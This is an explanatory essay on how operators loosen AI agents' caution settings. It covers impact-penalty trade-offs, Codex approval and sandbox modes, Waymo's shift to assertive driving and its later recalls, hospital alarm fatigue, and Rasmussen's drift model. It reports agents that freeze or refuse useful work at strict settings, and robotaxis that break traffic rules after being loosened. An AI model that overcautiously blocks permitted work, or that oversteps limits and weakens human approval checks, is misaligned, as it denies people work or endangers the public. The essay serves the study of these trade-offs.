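# Loosening of AI agents' conservatism settings under deployment and competitive pressure

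## What a conservatism setting is and who can change it

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as editing files, running commands, placing orders or driving a car. Many agents have a setting that makes them more careful but also slower or less useful. For example, a coding agent can be set to ask permission before each command, and a robotaxi can be set to wait for a wider gap in traffic. A conservatism setting is any adjustable value or mode of this kind. Loosening it means changing it so that the agent acts more freely, whether or not the change is wise.

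Whoever runs an agent always has a reason to loosen its conservatism settings, because caution interrupts work or slows trips every day, while its benefit is mostly accidents that do not happen. One view is that loosening is ordinary learning, in which a firm starts strict because it knows little and relaxes as it gains experience. A second is that organisations slide into accidents this way, one step at a time. A third is that the urge to loosen shows that caution is too disruptive, and that engineers should make it less so. There is little direct research on firms reducing a penalty on side effects, so most of the evidence comes from permission settings in coding agents, from robotaxis and from the older field of safety engineering.

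### The trade-off as a formula

The idea has its cleanest form in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A designer who rewards a cleaning robot for a clean floor may forget to mention the vase standing on it. Since nobody can list every vase in advance, researchers have proposed an impact penalty, a general charge for changing the world more than the task requires. The agent then picks the plan with the highest value of

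V − λP

V is the plan's value for the task, and P is its impact, meaning the size of its side effects. The penalty strength, λ (lambda), is a number from zero upward that sets how much extra task value the agent must gain to justify one more unit of impact. A higher λ means a more cautious agent.

P is the hardest of these symbols to define. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) explains that to compute it, an agent needs a default world to compare against, a measure of how far the actual world departs from it, and a model that predicts what its actions will do. Each of these can go wrong. For example, the world in which the agent does nothing is an unsafe default if the agent is steering a car into a bend, because the car could crash.

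Suppose an agent can do nothing, follow a careful plan, or follow a fast plan that gets more done but has more side effects.

| Plan | V | P | V − λP at λ = 0.5 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful plan | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| Fast plan | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | −22 |

The fast plan has 4 more units of value than the careful one and 6 more units of impact, so the agent chooses it whenever λ is below 4/6, or 2/3. Between 2/3 and 3, the agent follows the careful plan. Above 3, the impact penalty on even the careful plan exceeds its value, and the agent does nothing.

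Suppose an operator, the firm or person who deploys the agent, measures only V. When the operator lowers λ from 1 to 0.5, they see V rise from 6 to 10 but don't see impact rise from 2 to 8. If each unit of impact does one unit of harm, the total, V minus harm, has fallen from 4 to 2.

The example also shows why λ is awkward to tune. Lowering it from 2.9 to 0.7 changes nothing, but lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 quadruples the impact. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), designers often start with a high λ and reduce it until the agent does what they want. Loosening is therefore a normal part of choosing the setting. Lindner and colleagues consider this procedure insufficient because a fixed step can jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe, as a step from 3.1 to 0.6 would here.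 The range of useful values can also be much narrower than intuition suggests.

Changing λ cannot fix every fault. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether that waste is oxygen or poison. If λ is high, the system leaves the plant idle, and if λ is low, it runs the plant but may well choose the reaction that produces less waste of a more toxic kind.

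### What happened when researchers turned the dial

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) measured the trade-off in a grid game. Cells come alive and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells, then heads for an exit. Green patterns near its targets break easily, and the agent is neither rewarded for sparing them nor told to do so.

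During training, the agent lost λ points for each cell it changed from the starting board and regained them if it restored the cell. Wainwright and Eckersley tested agents trained with different values of λ on 100 fixed levels per task, playing each level ten times. They measured side effects separately from this penalty, by comparing the green patterns after the agent's visit with the same patterns left undisturbed. The averages below are for boards without random elements, with a limit of about 1,000 steps per level. Performance and damage are given as fractions of the possible maximum.

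| λ | Building: performance | Building: steps | Building: damage | Removal: performance | Removal: steps | Removal: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 569 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 87 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 980 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 566 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 978 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 |

The scores vary a lot between levels, so small differences between rows mean little. Someone who looked only at performance and speed would lower λ to zero on both tasks, and on the removal task the agent would finish in an eighth of the time. But damage to the green patterns would nearly triple. At the strict end of the range, many agents never finished a level.

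The penalty did worse on other boards. In removal-task levels with a "spawner", which keeps producing new yellow cells at random, a penalty of 0.5 raised disturbance of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying new growth to return the board to its starting state. On a third task, where the agent only had to find the exit past fragile moving patterns, a penalty of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage. Anyone in charge of that agent would be right to remove the penalty. A higher λ makes an agent safer only to the extent that P measures something that matters.

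Wainwright and Eckersley thought that a strength of 1.0 gave a fair compromise on the two tasks in the table. They concluded more generally that "no single impact penalty is unambiguously optimal".

Later work on the same game reduced the tradeoff between reward and side effects but did not eliminate it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) stopped counting changed cells and instead penalised actions that alter the agent's ability to pursue another, randomly generated goal. On an easy building task, their agent kept 98% of the reward of an unpenalised agent with just over half the side effects. With spawners on the board, it earned 111% of the reward with 39% of the side effects. On a more crowded building task, it earned less than the unpenalised agent and still caused 63% of the side effects. Raising the penalty weight λ far enough still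 made the agent stop moving.

In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a second agent only to avoid side effects, then pushed the working agent to behave more like it. The results depended strongly on the strength of that push. Agents that performed well often caused many side effects, and those with few side effects often did very little. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside this game. Failures and task performance both fell in every agent tested as safety was given higher priority, although a better method gave more performance for the same level of safety.

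That last finding matters to the dispute about loosening because there are two ways to get more out of a cautious agent. One is to move along the curve by lowering λ, and the other is to shift the curve by building a better P or a better learner. Someone who controls only λ can do only the first.

### Settings in agents now in use

Most deployed language-model agents have no explicit λ. They don't compute an impact score for a shell command and subtract it from the value of the finished program. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is an exception in research. It gives such agents an explicit λ that adjusts during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a target. Deployed products resemble V − λP only in structure. They have some control that trades task performance against side effects, and the person who holds it sees one of these better than the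 other.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes two separate controls. The sandbox mode limits what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval. In the standard preset, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needs approval before it touches anything outside the folder or goes online. The documentation recommends starting in read-only mode for folders without version control, where bad edits are harder to undo.

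An operator can loosen this setting by allowing network access or by sending approval requests to a second AI model, which approves low-risk actions and refuses the most dangerous ones. The operator can also turn off approval prompts, which is generally called auto-approve. The loosest mode has neither a sandbox nor approvals. Its option name begins with "dangerously", its short alias is "yolo", and OpenAI advises against using it.

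The sandbox and the approval prompts are independent controls, so settings are hard to rank at a glance. Codex in a read-only sandbox with all prompts off never asks for approval and cannot change a file. An agent that asks constantly but can access everything may be riskier, depending on how carefully the person reads its requests.

λ is comparable to a sandbox, although a sandbox sets a fixed limit and λ penalises impact. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can be read as the penalty rate at which an agent penalised for impact behaves the same way as an agent under a fixed limit. In the three-plan example, a rule that forbids any impact above 2 produces the careful plan, as does any λ between 2/3 and 3. Raising the limit to 8 or lowering λ below 2/3 produces the fast plan instead.

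Other settings are written in words. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the company's written rules for model behaviour, lists considerations for controlling side effects, including a preference for reversible steps and for actions in proportion to the goal. The model should balance these against finishing the task quickly and effectively, which is the same trade-off as in a numeric setting. The effect of such wording on task success varies by model. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of safety awareness in agents that operate computers, compared an ordinary prompt with a safety-aware one on 56 harmless tasks. Across four open models, the change in success rate with the safety-aware prompt ranged from a loss of 8.9 percentage points to a gain of 3.6.

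In a robotaxi, the equivalent of a conservatism setting is the car's driving style, especially how readily it yields. This includes how long it waits at a junction, how much room it leaves a cyclist, and whether it gives way to a driver who is pushing in. A car that yields to everyone is slow and blocks the traffic behind it. Yielding less makes it faster but leaves less room for other people's mistakes.

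### Developer, operator and user

Three parties can change these settings: the developer who builds the agent or its underlying model, the operator who deploys it, and the user who gives it tasks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same distinction between itself, the operators who build on its API, and end users. Other sources use these terms differently, which causes confusion. OpenAI's Model Spec uses "developer" for the outside firm that Anthropic calls an operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "operator" for the user who keeps the tightest control over the agent.

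The developer decides which settings exist and sets their starting values. The Knight essay argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. The developer also reserves control over some limits. In OpenAI's scheme, neither the outside firm nor the user can override the hard rules, which mainly concern catastrophic risk, physical harm and breaches of law. Most of the other rules are defaults that the outside firm or the user can change.

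Defaults have a large effect because most people have no particular reason to change them. When a developer changes a default, the agent becomes more or less cautious for every operator who never chose a setting. For example, recent versions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code start most interactive sessions in a mode where a second model reviews actions in place of the user, though administrators can disable that mode and users can switch out of it.

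Operators work within the developer's limits and can set narrower ones for their own staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company does this as an operator of its own product. Its administrators permit only the read-only and project-folder sandboxes, so employees cannot choose the mode with no sandbox. They also keep a list of approved network destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Within those limits, the stated aim is for low-risk everyday work to be "frictionless", so the second-model reviewer is on and employees can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The company's logs record how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and staff use them to see where the rollout "still needs tuning". The security team also uses the logs to investigate suspicious events, so the company looks at both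 friction and risk. However, the logs record every instance of friction but may contain no recognisable sign of an accident that was prevented.

Users usually have the least control, limited to switching modes for a session or answering a prompt. But one party can hold more than one role. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a personal laptop is both operator and user, with no administrator above them. A robotaxi company such as Waymo is both developer and operator because it builds the driving software and runs the service, and the passenger has no say over how the car merges.

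### What a lowered setting can mean

If an outsider knows only that an operator cut λ from 1 to 0.6 and that the agent switched from the careful plan to the fast one, at least three different histories fit those facts.

The operator may have learned from careful measurement that the fast plan's impact is 3, not 8 as previously estimated. If each unit of impact should subtract 1 from a plan's value, the fast plan is worth 7 and the careful plan 4, so the agent was wrong to avoid the fast plan. Correcting P would be the cleaner fix, but if the operator cannot change P, lowering λ is a justified loosening that can produce the right behaviour.

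The operator may instead still believe the figure of 8 but want the fast plan anyway, because a rival is ahead or because most of the harm would fall on other people. That gamble might be reckless, but someone chose it deliberately and could in principle explain why.

In the remaining history, no one makes such a decision. The operator lowers λ from 1 to 0.9 after a quiet month, then to 0.8, then to 0.7. None of these steps changes the agent's behaviour, and each makes the next look harmless. The step to 0.6 looks like the others, but it crosses 2/3. Impact quadruples, the value of the work jumps, and if the extra impact rarely causes harm, the following month is quiet too. Drift is this kind of movement toward the point of failure, without any single decision to accept the risk. It is closely related to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called "normalization of deviance", in which people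 come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed it.

These cases differ in whether anyone estimated the impact again before making the change, and whether the new estimate could have come out the other way. Neither the value of λ nor a few uneventful months afterwards is enough to tell them apart.

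## The view that operators should loosen settings as they learn

A developer must choose default settings before any operator has used the agent. A strict default is often sensible then, because nobody yet knows how much harm the agent's side effects will do. After a few months, the operator has records of what the agent did and what went wrong. On this view, an operator who never relaxes the setting is ignoring those records.

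The three plans from the previous section can illustrate the argument with numbers. The careful plan had a value of 6 and an impact of 2, and the fast plan had a value of 10 and an impact of 8. Suppose that each unit of impact does 0.5 units of harm for 90% of operators and 6 units for the other 10%. A developer who cannot tell the two groups apart expects 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.05 units of harm per unit of impact, and so sets λ at about 1. The agent then follows the careful plan, which is worth 3.9 on average after subtracting harm, compared with 1.6 for the fast plan.

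An operator who learns that the figure for their own work is 0.5 should lower λ to 0.5, because the fast plan is then worth 6 and the careful plan 5. If the figure is 6, the operator should raise λ until the agent does nothing, since even the careful plan does more harm than good. Nine in ten operators are right to loosen the developer's default, even though it was reasonable, so widespread loosening is not in itself a sign of recklessness.

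Operators also know best which group they are in. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a spare copy of a project can ignore a deleted folder, but a firm that runs the same agent on its live customer database cannot. The developer has to pick one starting value for both. This argument supports tightening as much as loosening, although operators have more reason to notice when a setting is too strict.

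Excess caution can do harm besides delaying work. For example, people who receive too many warnings stop paying attention to them. With coding agents, this is called approval fatigue, and Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action in its study of agent autonomy. The fullest accounts of operators loosening a setting for this reason come from robotaxis and hospital monitors.

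### Waymo's change of driving style

For years, Waymo's robotaxis had a reputation in San Francisco for giving way to everyone. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that a Waymo arriving at a stop sign at the same time as another car would wait for the other to go, and would let in drivers trying to get around a left-turning car. This made the cars slow and sometimes left them stranded. One frequent passenger avoided taking them downtown after a Waymo sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture from it.

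During 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars had become bolder. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed the change to expand in such a busy city, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

Ludwick also argued that traffic rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, so a human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will cross the line to get past. Waymo's cars now do the same. The stricter setting is therefore not always safer or more lawful, because a car that stays behind the truck obstructs traffic and leaves the drivers behind it to find their own way around.

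Other reported behaviour is harder to defend. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo make a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign and pulled it over. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. The officers could not issue a ticket because California law at the time did not let them cite a car without a driver. Bindley also describes a Waymo that left a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian told her that another Waymo had started to accelerate as soon as he was past its front.

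The evidence is weaker for rolling stops, in which a car slows at a stop sign without halting. One resident passed on a friend's account of a Waymo doing this, and Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop. Ludwick would not comment on particular incidents but said the cars are designed to follow the rules of the road.

All this evidence comes from newspapers and consists of a few incidents and the company's explanation. Ludwick explained why Waymo wanted a bolder style but gave no estimate of the added risk. Waymo may well have made one, but without it, outsiders can't tell whether the company loosened the setting because it had learned that the old style was stricter than safety required.

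### The recalls and the crash record

Regulators' first concern was school buses. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus with its stop arm out. Coglianese (2026) writes in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the fault could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then pass it. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on November 17, and it filed a formal recall on December 10. Wilson (2026) gives the number of cars as 3,067 in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*.

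In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations. In April and May, Waymo cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

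Over the same period, Waymo reported far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's September 2026 count as 841 fewer crashes over 271 million driverless miles, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

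An outside study also favours Waymo, by a smaller margin and on a different measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% difference over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more doubtful, because data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on crashes by human drivers.

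On November 6, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents in the agency's earlier investigation had happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding, and that Waymo reports no citations since March. By this count, the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have had some effect, since Waymo's fleet was growing and more driving means more encounters with buses.

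Waymo's cars also kept entering closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

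On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, which apparently cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries, and by the end of the month its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on November 6.

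None of these accounts links any of the recalls to the assertive driving style. The stated fault in the construction zones was that the software failed to recognise the closures, and a car that doesn't know a ramp is closed will take it even if it drives cautiously. The school-bus fault fits assertive driving better, because an impatient driver would also stop and then go ahead, but the car may instead have misread the bus. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the cause.

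The crash record doesn't show that the bolder style was safe either. Waymo had driven about 100 million driverless miles by the time of Bindley's article, so a large share of the 271 million came after the change, and the good average doesn't come only from the politer years. The company's figure for serious crashes improved from 91% fewer than human drivers in December 2025 to 95% fewer in the autumn of 2026. But nobody has published a comparison with politer Waymos on the same streets, and the software was changing in other ways too. Assertive driving might have made the cars less safe while other improvements more than made up for it. The case shows that an operator can loosen settings and still have a good overall record, but it doesn't show what caused the failures.

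### Cardiac alarms in a Boston hospital

Hospital heart monitors are a better-documented case. Their alarm limits are adjustable settings that trade caution against disruption, and a nurse who hears mostly false alarms is in much the same position as a programmer who approves mostly harmless commands. Unlike an AI agent, though, a monitor only raises an alarm and leaves the response to staff.

Manufacturers set hospital monitors to miss almost no dangerous heart rhythms, so the monitors often sound false alarms. Pelter and Drew (2015) report in *Harm From Alarm Fatigue* that the monitors at 77 intensive-care beds sounded 381,560 alarms in a month, or 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms the researchers checked, 88.8% were false. One patient with a weak electrical signal accounted for 45% of the alarms checked.

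So much noise is dangerous. WHYY's *Beep, beep, beep* describes research in which nurses who had received 80 or more alarms in the previous two hours took several times as long to respond to the next one. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recorded 98 cases of alarm-related harm, 80 of them fatal, between January 2009 and June 2012. It believes hospitals report only a small fraction of such cases.

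The cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center had about 12,000 alarms a day, according to NPR's *Silencing Many Hospital Alarms Leads To Better Health Care* (2014). Deborah Whalen, a nurse manager there, and her colleagues wrote a 2014 article in the *Journal of Cardiovascular Nursing* on how they reduced that number. The hospital's task force of nurses, doctors and engineers first reviewed the research, collected data on the alarms and watched how staff responded. The monitors gave two beeps for a warning and three for a crisis. Most of the noise came from warnings, and nurses rarely answered them.

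The hospital therefore silenced most of the warnings, although the monitors still recorded them for staff to review. It upgraded a few to crisis alarms, including the one for a pause in heart rhythm. AMN Healthcare's *Alarm Fatigue Pilot Shows More Technology Isn't Always the Answer* reports that the hospital also set crisis alarms for heart rates below 45 or above 130 beats per minute. An analysis in AAMI's *Alarms Research* found that raising the upper limit from 120 to 130 could remove more than half of heart-rate alarms.

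Nurses also gained the authority to adjust the limits for individual patients. An athlete's resting heart rate, for example, may safely fall below 45, which would set off the default alarm all night. Staff had previously needed a doctor's order to change a setting. Under the new rule, a nurse could change it at once if a second nurse agreed, and they then told a doctor. Whalen justified requiring two nurses by saying that two together had never made a bad decision, Yasinski reports in *Decreasing Deadly Desensitization*. The hospital also required every nurse to score at least 90% on an exam on heart rhythms, according to ECRI Institute, a patient-safety organisation that named the project a finalist for an award.

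In a six-week trial, audible alarms on the unit fell by 89%, from about 90,000 a week to 10,000, and average noise dropped from 90 decibels to 72. The staff found no harm to heart patients from missed alarms, and "code blue" resuscitation emergencies fell by half. When the hospital extended the new defaults to all 310 of its monitored beds outside intensive care, alarms at those beds fell by 60%.

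This looks like sound learning because the hospital studied the alarms before changing them, then used its findings to tighten some settings as well as loosen others. The evidence on patients is weaker than the evidence on noise. Comparing one ward before and after a change cannot show that the change caused the fall in emergencies, and six weeks is a short time to look for rare deaths.

Other hospitals had less success. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve* reports that new defaults in one intensive care unit reduced the targeted alarms by 24% but did not relieve alarm fatigue or improve nurses' practice. In *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017) found that staff had adjusted the heart-rate limits for only 51% of patients, and that the adjustments did not reduce alarms.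 People who are allowed to change a setting may not change it, or may change it badly. The differences between hospitals also fit the argument from local knowledge. Vockley (2015), in *Clinical Alarm Management Compendium*, warns that alarm problems vary even between units of one hospital, so no standard template will solve them.

### What daily experience leaves out

The main objection to this view is that operators learn mostly about what happens often. Pelter and Drew describe a 54-year-old man admitted to hospital with chest pain and a suspected heart attack. His monitor kept sounding the alarm for a stopped heart. A nurse checked him several times and found him well each time, and a doctor who came to look was not concerned. They silenced all his alarms. About four hours later, the nurse found him dead, probably from a heart rhythm disturbance that a working alarm would have detected.

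They had checked, and they were right that the monitor was misreading this patient. But the false alarms didn't show how likely he was to have a real emergency later that night. An operator who has watched a coding agent run hundreds of harmless commands is in a similar position. If a disaster happens once in a thousand tasks, a hundred tasks without one are almost no evidence against that risk.

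Waymo's recalls fit this pattern too. Its cars have driven far enough to give plenty of evidence about ordinary collisions, but the recalls concerned closed lanes, stopped school buses and police officers directing traffic, which cars encounter much less often. Waymo can also draw on the experience of thousands of cars, while most people who run a coding agent have only their own experience to go on.

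A defender of loosening can reply that strict settings also carry rare dangers. In 2010, a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital died after his heart rate fell and nobody came. Pelter and Drew write that no one on duty recalled hearing the repeated alarms that preceded his cardiac arrest, while Yasinski reports that a nurse had turned an alarm off. Either way, the excess alarms had left him less protected than a more selective setting would have. In the case of the 54-year-old man, Pelter and Drew say staff should have tried another electrode position to get a clearer signal, which could have stopped the false alarms without disabling the real ones.

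The defender can also point out that an operator need not loosen every setting at once. Boston Medical Center silenced the alarms that staff rarely needed to act on and kept the ones for emergencies. This is a good answer, but it depends on knowing in advance which events are dangerous. The hospital could rely on decades of medical research into which heart rhythms kill people, rather than on a few quiet weeks on the ward. Operators of new AI agents have much less evidence to rely on.

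It also depends on having settings that operators can relax separately, as in OpenAI's Codex. A single λ does not allow this, because lowering it reduces the penalty for every side effect at once, whether the agent leaves behind a temporary file or deletes a database.

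## The view that settings drift toward danger under pressure

On the drift view, operators loosen settings mostly in response to the pressures of the week, such as a late project or a queue of prompts waiting for answers, rather than because of what they have learned from studying their records. Each small change stays because nothing goes wrong afterwards, and eventually the setting is one that nobody would have agreed to at the start.

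Researchers in safety engineering developed this view to explain accidents at chemical plants, on ferries and in spaceflight. Its application to AI is recent and rests mostly on analogy.

### Rasmussen's model

Jens Rasmussen studied industrial risk for several decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Accident reviews often named human error as a deciding factor in 70 to 80% of cases, usually because someone had broken a rule. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) replied that people practically never follow work rules to the letter. Civil servants can even strike by obeying every rule. An investigator will therefore find a broken rule behind almost any accident, but would also find one on days without accidents. Rasmussen wanted to know what moves ordinary work toward accidents.

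He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point that moves around inside three boundaries:

- At the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the organisation can afford.
- At the boundary of unacceptable workload, the work demands more than staff can give.
- At the boundary of acceptable performance, the work stops being safe. An accident may follow if nobody can undo the step that crossed it.

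Two steady pressures, which Rasmussen called gradients, act on the operating point. Managers want more output for less money, which pushes the point away from economic failure. Staff look for easier ways to do the job, which pushes it away from overload. The safety boundary lies opposite these two limits, so both pressures also push the point toward an accident.

The point also moves at random, because conditions change from day to day and people keep trying slightly different ways of working. Rasmussen compared this to the "Brownian movements" of molecules in a gas. People discover shortcuts through these small experiments. Someone skips a check on a busy afternoon, finds that the job goes faster, and skips it again the next day. An experiment that makes the job slower is less likely to last.

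A slight bias toward danger can have a large effect over time. Suppose an organisation starts 20 steps from the safety boundary and moves one step a week. If steps in both directions are equally likely, it has about a 5% chance of reaching the boundary within 100 weeks. If 60% of its steps go toward the boundary, it takes 100 weeks on average to get there. Someone who watched the organisation for only a month would struggle to tell whether it was drifting.

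Rasmussen wrote about factories and ships, but his model also fits a team that runs a coding agent. A slow agent costs money, and approval prompts add to the team's workload. The experiment might be a programmer turning the prompts off for one evening to meet a deadline. If the evening goes well, the programmer learns that the work is faster without prompts and sees no reason to turn them back on.

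The team can tell from bills and complaints when it is close to the first two boundaries. It is less certain where the safety boundary lies. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), which applies the model to hospitals, points out that only accidents give unambiguous information about that boundary.

### Why layered defences decay unseen

Engineers protect hazardous systems with several layers of defence, so that one failure is not enough to cause an accident. Rasmussen noted that when someone breaches one layer, the others still hold and nothing visible happens, so nobody learns that the system has lost some of its protection. Under steady pressure to cut costs, the layers tend to decay.

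Invented figures for a coding agent illustrate the effect. Suppose the agent attempts a destructive command once in 1,000 tasks, and a team gives it 10 tasks a day. The sandbox blocks 99% of these commands. An attentive person who reads the approval prompts catches 95% of the rest, while an inattentive person approves everything.

| Sandbox | Person reading prompts | Average time between accidents |
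|---|---|---|
| On | Attentive | 200,000 days |
| On | Inattentive | 10,000 days |
| Off | Attentive | 2,000 days |
| Off | Inattentive | 100 days |

If an administrator turns off the sandbox while someone still reads the prompts, or a programmer stops reading the prompts while the sandbox is on, the team will probably see no accident for years, so either person can point to a good record. If both make their change, each relying on the defence that the other has just removed, the team can expect an accident about every 100 days.

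Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge. Different people had designed the ship, loaded the trucks, managed passenger numbers, set the timetable and planned the crew's work. Each was trying to be cost-effective. Some of their decisions made the ship less stable, and others changed how the crew docked it. None could easily see from their own department how all these decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that an accident in such a system needs only a trigger. If an extra safety measure had prevented the final mistake, another would probably have triggered the accident later.

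Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin, the obvious remedy, would last. In the calculation above, starting 40 steps from the boundary instead of 20 only doubles the average time to reach it. People may also respond to the extra room by using it up. Safety campaigns can counter the pressure for efficiency, but only while someone keeps them going.

He preferred to find out where the boundaries are, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let them practise near those boundaries. He suggested that running close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding excessive margins, which are "likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure". Someone can therefore accept the drift view without wanting the strictest possible settings. If a coding agent asks permission for everything, its users may turn the prompts off altogether without having learned which commands are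 dangerous.

### Flirting with the margin

Organisations try to stay away from the safety boundary. According to Cook and Rasmussen, they develop a second line some distance inside it, which marks how far they think it is acceptable to go. Staff who notice they have crossed this line hurry back, and often call the episode a near miss.

People set this inner line, so they can move it. An organisation usually moves it inward after a painful, well-publicised accident. During a long quiet period, pressure encourages people to test whether the line needs to be so strict by deliberately working beyond it, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". This rarely causes an accident straight away, so people conclude that the line was too cautious and move it outward. Work that used to be an exception becomes normal, and the next test goes beyond the new line.

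One of their examples comes from a crowded hospital where surgeons had got used to starting operations before an intensive-care bed was free, expecting one to be free by the end. Once, the patient due to leave intensive care got worse and had to stay. The staff had already put the surgical patient under anaesthetic, and they had to cancel the operation. Until then a bed had turned up, so no accident had shown them that the practice was risky.

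The size of an organisation's swings matters as well as its average distance from the boundary. Cook and Rasmussen argue that one delayed discharge can shift a hospital a long way when every bed is full. Similarly, one more small cut in λ can take an agent across the boundary without it having come near before, as in the three-plan example.

Morrison and Wears (2017), in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, turned Rasmussen's model into a computer simulation. They describe an organisation as "flirting with the margin" when it operates at very high risk of catastrophic failure because its idea of acceptable performance has shifted. In a variety of scenarios, pressure for better performance reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen described. This shows that his account is consistent and that the forces in it are enough to cause drift. It can't show how strong those forces are in a real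 hospital or software firm, since the modellers chose the strengths to match his theory.

### O-ring erosion before *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber-like O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of its solid rocket boosters. They failed to seal, and the gas burned through the wall of a booster.

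For years, NASA had been finding O-ring damage after shuttle flights. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes reconstructing the agency's response from more than 122,000 pages of its documents and from transcripts of hearings and interviews. The same sequence recurred launch after launch. Engineers found erosion and treated it as a sign of danger. After they analysed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage, they reclassified it as an "acceptable risk", and the shuttle flew again and returned.

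The first of these decisions set a numerical limit for tolerable damage, and the safe flight that followed made it a precedent. When engineers found more erosion, they judged it against what NASA had already accepted, so the standard could loosen as the damage grew. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

The evidence also looked less alarming as it arrived than it does in a list. One flight would come back with damage, engineers would make a repair, and several undamaged flights would follow. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* mentions one such repair, a heat-resistant putty used as extra sealant. Some damage seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. Once erosion became frequent, staff considered it normal for the joint.

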